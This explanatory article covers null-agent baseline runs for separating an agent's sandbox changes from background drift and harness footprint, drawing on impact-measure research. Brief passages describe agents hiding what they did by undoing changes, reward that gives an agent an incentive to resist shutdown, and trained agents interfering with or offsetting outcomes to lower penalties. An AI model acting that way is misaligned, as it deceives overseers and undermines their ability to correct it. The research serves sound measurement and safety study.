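# Null-agent baseline runs: measuring how much an agent sandbox changes on its own

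## Why a before-and-after comparison does not show what an agent did

An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands or file edits, and carries them out through tools. To find out what an agent did, researchers commonly compare the computer's state before and after the run. But computers also change when nobody uses them, and the comparison lists those changes together with the agent's. A null-agent run, or null run, is a run of the test environment in which no agent acts. It starts from the same saved state as the agent's run and lasts as long, so anything that changes during it must have a cause other than the agent.

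The test environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where an agent can run under observation. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, while a container is lighter and shares its host's operating-system kernel. The operator can save a copy of the sandbox's state, called a snapshot, and start any number of identical runs from it. A state diff lists the files, processes and settings that differ between two moments or two runs.

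Before-and-after comparison is older than AI agents. *Virtual Machines in Computer Forensics Research* (Tebbutt and White, 2008) describes its use at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mainly to learn which files a software installation adds or alters. The procedure was to take a snapshot, perform an action, take a second snapshot and compare the two. Tools for the comparison are now easy to get. Ubuntu's *virt-diff* manual page describes one that compares file names, sizes, checksums and contents across two disk images. For agents that work on business records, *Agent-Diff* (2026) defines the diff as the database rows that were inserted, the rows that were deleted, and the rows that kept their identifying key but hold different values.

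Inferring a cause from such a list requires an assumption. *A general strategy for differential forensic analysis* (Garfinkel, Nelson and Young, 2012), which put the method into general form, states the assumption openly. Examiners look at the changes because "presumably, it was the activity of the subject" that turned the first image into the second. Atlassian's *Introducing vmdiff*, which presents a tool for comparing whole virtual machines, raises the obvious doubt about this assumption by asking whether anything changes on a computer whose owner walks away from the keyboard.

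### A constructed example

Suppose a Linux virtual machine runs a web application for 60 minutes while an agent corrects one wrong setting. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Afterward, the state diff contains 143 changed paths (full names of files or directories). Someone who attributed all 143 changes to the agent would conclude that a small repair had disturbed much of the system.

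Now the same snapshot runs for 60 minutes without an agent, many times over. In every one of these null runs the same 110 paths change. Another 200 paths change only occasionally, each with probability 0.02 per run and independently of the rest. The expected number of changes in a null run is therefore

110 + 200 × 0.02 = 114.

About four fifths of the entries on the original list would have appeared even if nobody had touched the machine. The null run is a practical stand-in for the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The term is used in impact-measure theory, the study of how to define and limit an AI system's side effects.

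### What changes when nobody acts

Background drift is any change in the sandbox's state that happens without action by the agent. Scheduled maintenance causes much of it. Linux systems use timers to start jobs at set times or intervals, and a fresh installation of Ubuntu 21.04 has about a dozen active. *Ubuntu periodic tasks* lists several, including timers that rotate logs, clean out temporary files, update the manual-page index, fetch and install package updates, and refresh firmware information.

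These jobs tend to cluster. A system log in *mystifying daily activity in journal* (Miata, 2023) shows three of them starting within the same second on an openSUSE machine, 47 seconds after midnight: the manual-page update, the log rotation and the update of a file-name index. A 60-minute run that spans midnight would include all three, but not one in mid-afternoon, so an hourly average of drift can mislead. Desktop systems do similar housekeeping. *Last Week on My Mac* (Eclectic Light Company, 2026) describes how macOS once used nightly scripts for this work and later moved it to a central scheduler of background tasks.

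How active an idle machine is also depends on its operating system. *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025) counted the kernel's writes to memory on several machines that had been booted and then left alone for 30 minutes to settle. Windows 10 produced about three times as many write events per minute as Linux. The machines were therefore still active after half an hour, although memory writes are not file changes and the ratio may not hold for a disk diff.

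The ordinary sources differ in the traces they leave, and in whether those traces recur from one null run to the next:

| Source of drift | What appears in a state diff | Does it recur across null runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Files that grow; after rotation, renamed or compressed files | Same paths as a rule, different contents |
| Timers | Whatever the scheduled job writes | Only if the runs cover the same scheduled times |
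| Caches | Entries added or discarded | Partly |
| Package updates | Package lists, programs, libraries | Depends on what the distributor has published since |
| Database housekeeping | Data files rewritten or compacted, journal files recycled | Often the same paths, at varying times |
| Clocks | Timestamps attached to files and inside them | The values differ every time |
| Random names | Temporary files and directories with random suffixes | The file recurs, its name does not |
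| Process numbers | The process list, and files that store a process number | Varies with the order in which programs start |
| Network content | Downloaded pages, feeds and responses | Depends on the outside service |

A single event can produce several entries in a before-and-after comparison. Log rotation, for example, typically renames the current file, renumbers the older copies, and creates an empty file under the original name. Comparing plain file lists makes this worse because, as Garfinkel and colleagues point out, a renamed file appears as one deletion and one creation. One extra process early in a run can also produce many differences, because Linux normally assigns process numbers in sequence and the extra process shifts the numbers of those that start later.

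### The harness as a third cause

Some of the 143 paths may come from the harness rather than from the agent or the background. The harness is the software that starts the agent, connects it to a model and to tools, and records what happens. The changes it makes are called the harness footprint. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe one in unusual detail in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a Debian virtual machine, took a disk image after each action, and compared consecutive images for files created, deleted, renamed, modified or given new timestamps. They had to filter out what they call "system background noise" before studying the rest.

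Much of what remained was the assistant's own bookkeeping: transcripts of every session, an index of sessions, backup copies of the configuration, and a daily log in the temporary directory. Early in start-up, OpenClaw also deletes its log files that are more than 24 hours old, so launching the software can remove files before the language model has chosen any action. An investigator with only a diff could not tell those deletions from ones the model ordered.

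The footprint can also keep growing after the agent's last message. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether personal agents carry flattery over into their stored memories, and its protocol waits for the framework's background memory updates to finish before saving the state. Grading software also leaves traces, so *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for training agents, restores the state that the grader has modified.

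One remedy is to move the harness out of the sandbox. In *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, the harness calls the model from outside the container and extracts state changes after individual commands. Running the harness outside keeps model traffic out of the diff, and the short interval around each command leaves less time for drift. This method is less reliable for delayed effects, such as a service that fails ten minutes after an edit.

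### Drift and nondeterminism

Drift over time is a difference between the start and end of one run, while nondeterminism is a difference between the ends of two runs that began identically. In the constructed example, the same 110 regular paths drift in every null run, so which of them change is perfectly predictable. Each of the other 200 paths has a 2% chance of changing in a given run. About four of them change per run, rarely the same ones, and two null runs differ on about eight paths on average (200 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 7.8). Even the regular paths may differ in content between runs, since a log that grows in both will record different times in each.

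The agent's own behavior also varies between runs. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. Asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks instead. They trace the variation to random sampling in the model, small differences in the context that the software assembles for it, and replies from outside services. Configuration files and directory layouts were the same each time, but the model's text and choice of tools varied. The sandbox also has to stay the same in less visible ways. *Sandman* cites studies in which a rebuilt system image or a different resource setting changed the results of coding evaluations.

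Repeating the agent's run and keeping only the changes that occur every time removes occasional background changes but not regular ones. James, Gladyshev and Zhu (2013), in *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis*, tried the equivalent on Windows XP. They opened Internet Explorer 400 times while recording system activity and discarded every trace that was missing from any run. This reduced about 11,000 traces to about 4,000, which still included consistent noise. In the constructed example, repetition would remove the 200 occasional paths but leave all 110 regular ones, because those also change in every agent run.

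Identifying the changes that occur regularly on their own requires runs without the agent's actions. Malware analysts have used this approach for years. *LO-PHI* (2017) describes a system that observes malicious programs from outside the infected machine. It reports first running a harmless Windows program ten times, then building a filter from the events that occurred frequently in those runs and applying it to recordings of malware runs.

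### Environments that stand still and environments that move

Some test environments avoid background drift by construction. ThinkingBox, a sandbox for agents that handle tasks such as hotel bookings and insurance claims, is a clear case. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the side effects of a run as

e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ),

where s₀ is the state at the start, s_T the state at the end, ρ the record of the agent's observations and actions, and Δ a procedure specific to the task that extracts what changed. Every attempt begins from an identical s₀ in an isolated session. Only the agent directly invokes tools that change records; a simulated user answers its questions but cannot edit a booking. A null run in such an environment should produce an empty diff of the business records.

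This allows very strict grading. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, the test computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, from the database after the run and compares it with the hash of the correct result. One extra row written by a maintenance job would make a flawless agent fail. Microsoft therefore says that grading by final state requires the benchmark to control the starting point and "every way the state can change".

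Runs can still be nondeterministic in a sandbox that does not drift. Li and colleagues report that, over 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts but passed all 20 on only 47.53% of tasks. The starting records were fixed and there was no background activity, so the variation probably came from the model and the simulated user.

In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) object to an "implicit assumption" in much agent work that meaningful changes in an environment result from the agent's own actions. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications, including an email client and a stock-trading site. While the agent works, a server plays back a scripted sequence of events, by default over ten minutes, so messages arrive and share prices move whatever the agent does. In 20 of the tasks, the condition the agent is waiting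 for never occurs, and the agent passes only if it is still working or watching when time runs out. Those tasks differ from null runs because an agent is present. The same is true of the tests in which benchmark designers use do-nothing agents to check their scoring.

In one SentinelBench task, the script and the agent both change the same database entry. The agent must report when a certain colleague sends a file, and the grader checks that the message exists and has been read. The script creates the message, and the agent marks it as read by opening it. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) also reports that the server cancels all remaining events once the agent signals that it has finished. An agent that stops after three minutes will therefore usually leave fewer background changes than one that stops after nine.

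The background changes in SentinelBench are known in advance because its designers wrote the timeline. An ordinary Linux sandbox also changes on its own, but it has no scripted timeline. Null runs are one way to measure those changes.

### What null runs help to answer

The simplest use of null runs is to estimate how much changed beyond the background. In the constructed example, 143 paths changed and 114 were expected, an excess of about 29. This excess is not a count of the agent's changes, because the agent may have written to some of the 110 files that change anyway, which would not raise the total, and part of the excess may be harness footprint.

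Identifying the agent's changes requires the names of the changed paths. A file that changed in the agent's run but in none of many null runs is a good candidate. With only one or two null runs, a file that occasionally changes on its own can show the same pattern. If a file changes in every null run, its contents need a closer look to tell whether the agent changed it too.

Whether an effect is larger than drift depends on the noise floor, which is the size or set of differences between null runs. The number of changed paths in the example's null runs has a standard deviation of about 2, so most totals fall between 110 and 118, and 143 is far outside that range. If the agent's run had changed only the one setting it was meant to repair, the expected total would have been 115, which is indistinguishable from a null run by count alone. The configuration file's name in the diff would still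 reveal the repair if that file never changes in null runs.

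## Choosing the baseline: starting state, no action at all, or no action from a given step

The baseline is the state we compare the sandbox's final state with. In the constructed example, the baseline was the starting snapshot, and the comparison found 143 changed paths. Using the end of a null run as the baseline would have produced a different list. Much of the theory about choosing a baseline comes from work on training agents to avoid side effects, where a poor choice leads to visibly strange behavior.

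These attempts use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer decides what earns reward and can easily forget something. A robot that earns reward only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general remedy, which subtracts a penalty for disturbing the environment. At each step the agent receives

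r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; b_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t the action, r the reward for the task, and b the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline state, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. What to compare with and how to measure the difference are therefore separate decisions. In the constructed example, the baseline was the starting snapshot and the deviation measure was the number of changed paths.

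One deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested, unreachability, depends on how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline state. It takes its maximum value after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. They proposed relative reachability instead:

d(x; b) = (1/N) Σ_s max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

Here x is the current state, N is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s and 0 if it cannot. The measure is then the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but cannot reach from x. A related measure, attainable utility, compares how much reward the agent could still earn on a set of other tasks.

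None of these measures shows whether a difference is harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The controller may choose a reaction that produces little waste, nearly all of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. A count of changed paths has the same weakness, because a new log line and a destroyed database can each add one to the total.

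### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The **starting-state baseline**, s₀, is the state in which the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline**, s_t^(0), is the state at step t if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline**, s_t^(t−1), keeps everything the agent did up to step t−1 and replaces only its latest action with doing nothing.

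The number in parentheses is how many steps the agent takes before it goes idle. The researchers represent "doing nothing" with a no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, simulated grids that an agent moves through one square at a time. In one, set in a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, an eaten dish counts as a deviation, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the customer's food away, which they call interference. Under the inaction baseline, the customer also eats the dish in the comparison state, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

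In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every later step for the vase being intact. The agent's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the results of its own task in this way is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, because one step after the rescue the comparison state also contains a rescued vase.

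The experiments confirmed this. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. In the sushi world, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0, while both inaction baselines raised it close to 1. In the vase world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, but one with the inaction baseline and a common version of relative reachability scored 0. The stepwise baseline did well there, and so did the starting-state baseline, since a rescued vase is intact, as it was at the start.

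The results also depended on the deviation measure. With the unreachability measure, the agent did not interfere in the sushi world even under the starting-state baseline, because the belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum. One version of relative reachability avoided offsetting in the vase world because it did not penalize reversible moves.

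These are toy environments, and the researchers had a perfect model of what would follow each no-op. Someone with a real sandbox has to run it to see what happens when the agent does nothing.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole. When it breaks, the penalty doesn't count the breakage, because the comparison now starts with the vase already on the belt and the vase breaks in the comparison state too.

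The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The designer simulates two futures with no further actions, one from the state after the action and one from the state after a no-op, and compares them. In the vase case, the vase is broken in the future after the action, s_{t+2}^(t), and intact in the future after the no-op, s_{t+2}^(t−1). Earlier work compared the futures at one chosen moment, which misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

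Two years later, several of the same researchers changed their recommendation from the stepwise baseline to inaction from the start. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. After the door is opened, the baseline treats a broken vase as the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Inaction from the start avoids this problem because it compares the outcome with a house whose door was never opened.

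That recommendation brings offsetting back. They propose writing the task reward so that it continues for as long as the task stays done, which means the agent loses reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects, that some tasks have no distinct finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has an incentive to resist being shut down. They conclude that neither inaction baseline is satisfactory and that a new one is needed.

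In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest that the time scale matters. People usually want a robot to close the door it has just opened, but reversing a change made long ago can do serious harm, because others may have made decisions that rely on it. The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it to avoid penalizing an agent for inaction or more than once for the same action.

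### A penalty creates incentives, but a later measurement does not

An agent interferes or offsets because it gains by doing so. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues defines an interference incentive by removing the task reward and leaving only the side-effect term. The incentive exists if some course of action then earns more reward than the default of doing nothing. This definition applies only if the side-effect term is part of the agent's reward.

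If a researcher computes a state diff after the run and never feeds the result back to the agent, the choice of baseline can't affect the agent's reward, so it can't lead the agent to take sushi or return a vase to the belt. The main objection to the inaction baseline in the training literature therefore doesn't apply to null runs used as a measurement. It would apply if developers used the resulting scores to train or select later agents.

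Attribution errors do carry over. In the sushi restaurant, comparing only the states before and after a run would show the dish missing when the agent left it alone and still there when the agent interfered. An agent may also undo its own changes for reasons unrelated to any penalty, such as tidying up temporary files or hiding what it did. Comparing only final states will miss those changes under any baseline.

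### The same choice in a sandbox

A before-and-after diff uses the starting-state baseline, and a null run supplies the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline corresponds to forking the sandbox before each command, which means copying it while it runs, executing the command in one copy, and letting the other copy idle for the same time. Each comparison leads to different mistakes:

| Comparison | Baseline | What an observer may wrongly attribute to the agent | What an observer may miss |
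|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after diff | s₀ | Background drift and harness footprint | Background changes that the agent prevented |
| One null run | s_t^(0) | Drift that happened to differ between the two runs | Damage that would have happened anyway |
| Fork before each command | s_t^(t−1) | Lasting harm from a condition that the next command reverses | Delayed effects, if the comparison ends too early |

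A before-and-after diff can miss changes that the agent prevented. Suppose the agent switches off log rotation 20 minutes before the logs are due to rotate. The diff shows the altered timer setting but not the missed rotation. The logs do rotate in a null run, so comparing that run with the agent's run reveals the missed rotation.

Comparing the agent's final state with a null run's can also miss short-lived effects. If the agent deletes a temporary file that a cleanup job would have deleted half an hour later, the file is gone at the end of both runs. The agent had no lasting effect on that file, but another program may have needed it during that half hour.

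Delayed effects show the difference between forks and null runs. Suppose that in minute 20 of a 60-minute run, the agent schedules a job that will delete a directory in minute 45. A fork taken just before that command and compared right after it shows one new entry in the schedule. In every later fork, both copies contain the job, so the deletion happens in both and the comparison misses it. The null run still has the directory at minute 60, so comparing it with the agent's run reveals the deletion.

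Letting the forks run on to the end solves this, just as rollouts do in the theory. Suppose the agent issues one command at the start of each minute. Let s₆₀^(k) be the state at minute 60 if the agent acts for k minutes and the sandbox then idles. The sequence

s₆₀^(0), s₆₀^(1), s₆₀^(2), …, s₆₀^(60)

begins with the null run and ends with the agent's actual run. Each neighboring pair differs by one command, so without random variation the sequence divides the agent's total effect into contributions from single commands. The price is idle time. The branches last 60, 59, 58 minutes and so on, which adds up to 1,830 minutes, or 30.5 hours of sandbox time for a one-hour run, though the branches can run in parallel. Copying itself has become cheap. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores a sandbox's files and running processes within milliseconds by duplicating only what changed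 since the previous checkpoint.

Contributions from single commands can still mislead. The agent might correct a web server's setting by stopping the server, editing a file, and starting the server again. In the branch that idles after the stop command, the website stays down for the rest of the hour. The stop command then appears to do great damage and the start command to repair it, although the only result of the completed run is a corrected setting. Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts for the same reason, using the example of an agent that may jump but cannot prepare its landing. They suggest that the agent continue with its own policy in the rollout instead of doing nothing.

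Recent work on language-model agents uses a similar method, usually to find which action made a task fail. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before a chosen action by re-executing the earlier ones, and checks that every tool output matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the same model continue. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks software projects in a similar way and compares an action with a plausible alternative. Neither paper measures what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

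Letting the model continue introduces a new source of error. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that rerunning from one step also redraws every later random choice, so a changed outcome may not come from the changed action. To account for this, ReplayRCA uses a paired placebo, which reinserts the agent's original action at the same point and lets the model continue afresh. Variation in the placebo runs comes from restarting and from chance. But the method depends on a deterministic environment. In an ordinary Linux sandbox, a single timestamp in a tool's output would make the byte-for-byte check fail.

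The choice of baseline hardly matters in environments without background drift. The replicas of business software in *Agent-Diff* leave out notifications, analytics and caching, so a plain before-and-after diff is enough. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses no baseline state. It counts the agent's recorded write operations that fall outside an authorized set. This count excludes background drift, but it also excludes any later effects of authorized writes.

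### When doing nothing is not neutral

The standard objection to inaction baselines uses the example of driving. If an agent is steering a car along a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that under the stepwise baseline such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Using inaction from the start as the baseline does not always avoid this problem because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

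In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or sensible. The agent doesn't cause the default's bad outcomes, so the baseline should filter them out. This approach works well for measuring what the agent caused, but it is incomplete when the agent's job is to keep something going.

Suppose an agent must maintain a database whose disk is filling up. In the null run, the disk is full after 40 minutes and the database fails. If the same thing happens in the agent's run, the two final states look much alike, even though the agent failed to do its job. The comparison may also miss records that the agent damaged before the failure, if the failure damaged the same records in the null run. A run under the previous operator or a simple maintenance script would be a better baseline. Lindner and colleagues discuss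 the equivalent in training, a default policy that experts know to be safe. They consider such a policy slow to design and not always feasible, and they call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous, because an agent can be either present but idle or absent. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, choose absence. In their thought experiment, a signal must pass through an unstable gas to switch the AI on, and there is a tiny chance that the gas blocks it. They compare the probable future of the world given that the signal gets through with its probable future given that it doesn't. They would also seal the AI off so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any visible effect would then come from its decisions rather than its mere existence.

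In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define transition probabilities for each action the agent can take and a separate set, P_∅, for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. Their threshold is the value that people would get from that world, and an agent that does worse is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the threshold without being a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point for judging how bad an outcome is. Their baseline world also changes over time, since people in it continue to improve things.

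In a sandbox, the difference between an idle agent and no agent is mostly the changes made by the harness itself, and whether a null run should include them is a design choice. Armstrong and Levinstein face a similar problem with the AI's own electricity consumption, which depends on whether the AI is turned on, however harmless it is. They exclude that consumption from the comparison but would include the consumption of a whole county, where the AI's share is probably too small to distinguish from normal variation.

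### When the world without the agent is random

Naiff and Goel point out that in an environment with random events, the inaction baseline is a random variable, not a single state. One null run therefore gives only one of its possible values. Small disturbances can also have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election, and so happens to decide the result. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many other trivial events could have done the same. They propose comparing the probabilities of broadly described outcomes instead of comparing individual histories.

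*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) puts a version of this idea into practice in a test environment built on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell in a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbors it has. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing and break easily, and the test is whether the agent leaves them intact. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new live cells next to themselves at random, so these levels develop differently from run to run even if the agent does nothing.

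The side-effect score compares two distributions of states. If the agent's episode ends at time t, the researchers run a copy of the level without the agent to time t, then record its states over the next 1,000 steps. They also record 1,000 states from the level the agent played in, after the episode ends. For each square and each type of cell, they calculate a density, which is the share of recorded states in which that type occupies the square.

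They then measure the earth-mover distance between the two sets of densities, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times a penalty for distance. The penalty for moving a cell across D squares is tanh(D/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. It approaches 1, the penalty for creating or deleting a cell, as moves get longer. An object that the agent moves slightly therefore adds little to the score, and two random patterns of similar density are close even when no individual cells match.

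Wainwright and Eckersley also report the distance between two inaction distributions. In levels without randomness, the distributions are identical and the distance is exactly zero. In random levels, the distance with 1,000 samples is about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. If a level has 200 such cells on average, 1,000 samples leave a noise floor of about 20, and an agent whose true effect is 5 will be hard to detect. Reducing the noise floor to 2 would take a hundred times as many samples.

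Sampling 1,000 states from one long run requires much less computation than making 1,000 runs, but it assumes ergodicity, meaning that a single run passes through states over time in about the same proportions as many separate runs would show at one moment. Wainwright and Eckersley think this assumption is reasonable for SafeLife. Patterns there either settle down or keep regrowing on time scales far shorter than 1,000 steps, and the finite board has no room for rare structures that expand forever.

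An ordinary Linux sandbox does not meet this condition. Its logs keep growing, installed updates stay installed, and some jobs run only at night. The states of one null run between minutes 60 and 120 are therefore a poor substitute for the states of many null runs at minute 60. To get a distribution of states, a sandbox operator has to start many runs from the same snapshot.

SafeLife also showed interference outside the toy gridworlds. For comparison, Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. These agents did much worse at their tasks in levels with spawners, and in an otherwise empty region they tended to destroy the spawners rather than let new cells appear. The researchers want their own side-effect score used only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy that particular test and the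 result would reveal little about side effects in general.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, likewise used different baselines for training and scoring. During training, their agent received a penalty based on attainable utility, which compared each action with a no-op at the same step. The side-effect score was the distance between the green cells at the end of the episode and the green cells as they would have been "had the state evolved naturally" for the same number of steps. An agent that never disturbs green cells scores zero, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

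Their results also show when a starting-state baseline is good enough. In levels with spawners, the attainable-utility agent caused 39% as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty and earned 111% as much reward. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state wandered and usually earned nothing. In a level without spawners, where the task was to remove red cells, the same starting-state penalty prevented far more side effects than attainable utility did, though it also reduced reward somewhat.

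Researchers disagree about whether a distribution is the right baseline. Lindner and colleagues favor comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, because in a chaotic world a single alternative history will differ greatly from the real one. In 2021 they knew of no training method that made this comparison. Krakovna and colleagues took the opposite view in a 2020 paper. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Checking both requires a comparison with what would have happened under the same random events.

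An average can hide many of the agent's effects. Suppose that the person would have broken the vase in 10 of 100 runs if the agent had done nothing. If the agent prevents all 10 accidents but breaks the vase itself in 10 other runs, the overall rate is still 10%. Comparing the distributions gives a difference of zero, but comparing each run with what would have happened in that run without the agent's actions shows that the agent changed the outcome in 20 runs.

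Matching runs in this way means fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its chance events. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do that outside simulated environments. A sandbox running a normal operating system is hard to match this way because much of its randomness comes from network replies and process timing, which no single seed controls. Null runs of such a sandbox can show how often a file changes without an agent. But if the file changes in 2% of null runs and also changed in the agent's run, the null runs cannot show whether the agent caused that change.

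## Designing the run without an agent

The result of a null run depends on which parts of an agent's run the operator leaves out. Besides the agent's intended changes, an agent's run includes a login, the harness, and a good deal of reading and computing. Comparing the two runs cancels out the effects of whatever they share, so the difference includes the effects of everything the null run omits.

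### What takes the agent's place

In the constructed example, the agent's run changed 29 more paths than the 114 expected from the background. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3 of the 29 are login records, 12 are files written by the harness, 6 are caches and indexes that change because the agent reads and searches, and 8 are files that the agent creates or edits on purpose. If these groups do not overlap, the excess depends on the kind of null run:

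| What runs in the null run | Expected changed paths | Excess in the agent's run | Causes left in the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 114 | 29 | Login, harness, reading and load, deliberate changes |
| A process that only waits | 117 | 26 | Harness, reading and load, deliberate changes |
| The harness with a model that never acts | 129 | 14 | Reading and load, deliberate changes |
| The harness with a sham agent | 135 | 8 | Deliberate changes |

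Comparing an agent run with an empty sandbox measures the effect of the whole installation, which someone needs to know before putting an agent on a server. It shows little about the agent's own choices. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, supports two arrangements, and its *Core Concepts* gives sample code for both. An "installed" agent lives inside the container. In the sample code, Harbor refreshes the package lists, installs the download tool curl, and then installs the agent with pip, Python's package installer. A comparison with an empty null run would attribute all of these changes to the agent. An "external" agent sends its commands from outside. Harbor's own Terminus-2 works this way, but it types the commands into a tmux terminal session, which has to run inside the container.

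Running a process that only waits, such as a one-hour sleep command, in place of the agent takes almost no extra resources. If the operator starts it through the same login as the agent, both runs will contain the login records and the extra entry in the process list, so neither will show up as a difference.

To cancel out the harness's own changes as well, the operator can run the full harness and replace the model with a stub, a small program that replies but never requests an action. A real model told to do nothing is less reliable, since it may still explore the sandbox. Many harnesses treat a reply without an action as the end of the task and shut down, so the stub should delay its reply until the end of the observation window (the time between the starting snapshot and the recording of the final state). Even then, the harness will write a much shorter transcript than in a real run,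 so although the same files change, their contents and sizes will differ.

A sham agent is a script that reproduces the agent's load or its read-only calls but makes no deliberate changes. An operator can build one by taking the log of an agent's run, keeping the commands that only read, and repeating them at their original times. Running a test suite can leave compiled files behind, and a package search may refresh an index, so the operator has to decide which commands count as reading. A command that reads a file the agent created earlier will fail in the sham run. The script also fits only one agent run, because the same agent may read different files next time.

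A sham agent can also hide effects that the real agent caused. Suppose the agent's search unintentionally causes an indexing program to write several gigabytes and fill the disk. A sham agent would run the same search and fill the disk too, so the comparison would miss this effect. For a safety audit, the harness with a silent model is therefore the better default. Running both kinds of baseline also shows the side effects of reading, which in the example are the 6 paths that differ between the two null runs.

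### What both runs must share

Differences in uptime can have effects as large as the one under study. *Spike-Killer* (Zeng and Yang, 2026) describes using a language model, with a person approving its actions, to work out why a game stuttered on a Windows laptop. Before the changes, the laptop was running 318 processes and had 16.59 GB of memory available. Afterward it was running 221 and had 24.28 GB. But Zeng and Yang had restarted the laptop between the two measurements, so it had been up for 46.16 hours at the first and 0.14 hours, about eight minutes, at the second. A restart closes programs that have accumulated over two days. The drop of 97 processes therefore combines the effects of the changes and the restart, and Zeng and Yang do not attribute it to either.

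Another of their measurements suggests that the restart had a large effect on the process count. With the changes in place, they took ten readings over about a minute and found a median of 283 processes, 62 more than just after the restart. Other conditions may have differed too, such as which programs were open. A null run would have helped, in which they restarted the laptop without making the changes, waited eight minutes, and counted the processes. The ten readings also show how quickly the count can change on an untouched machine, as it fell from 283 to 266 within that minute.

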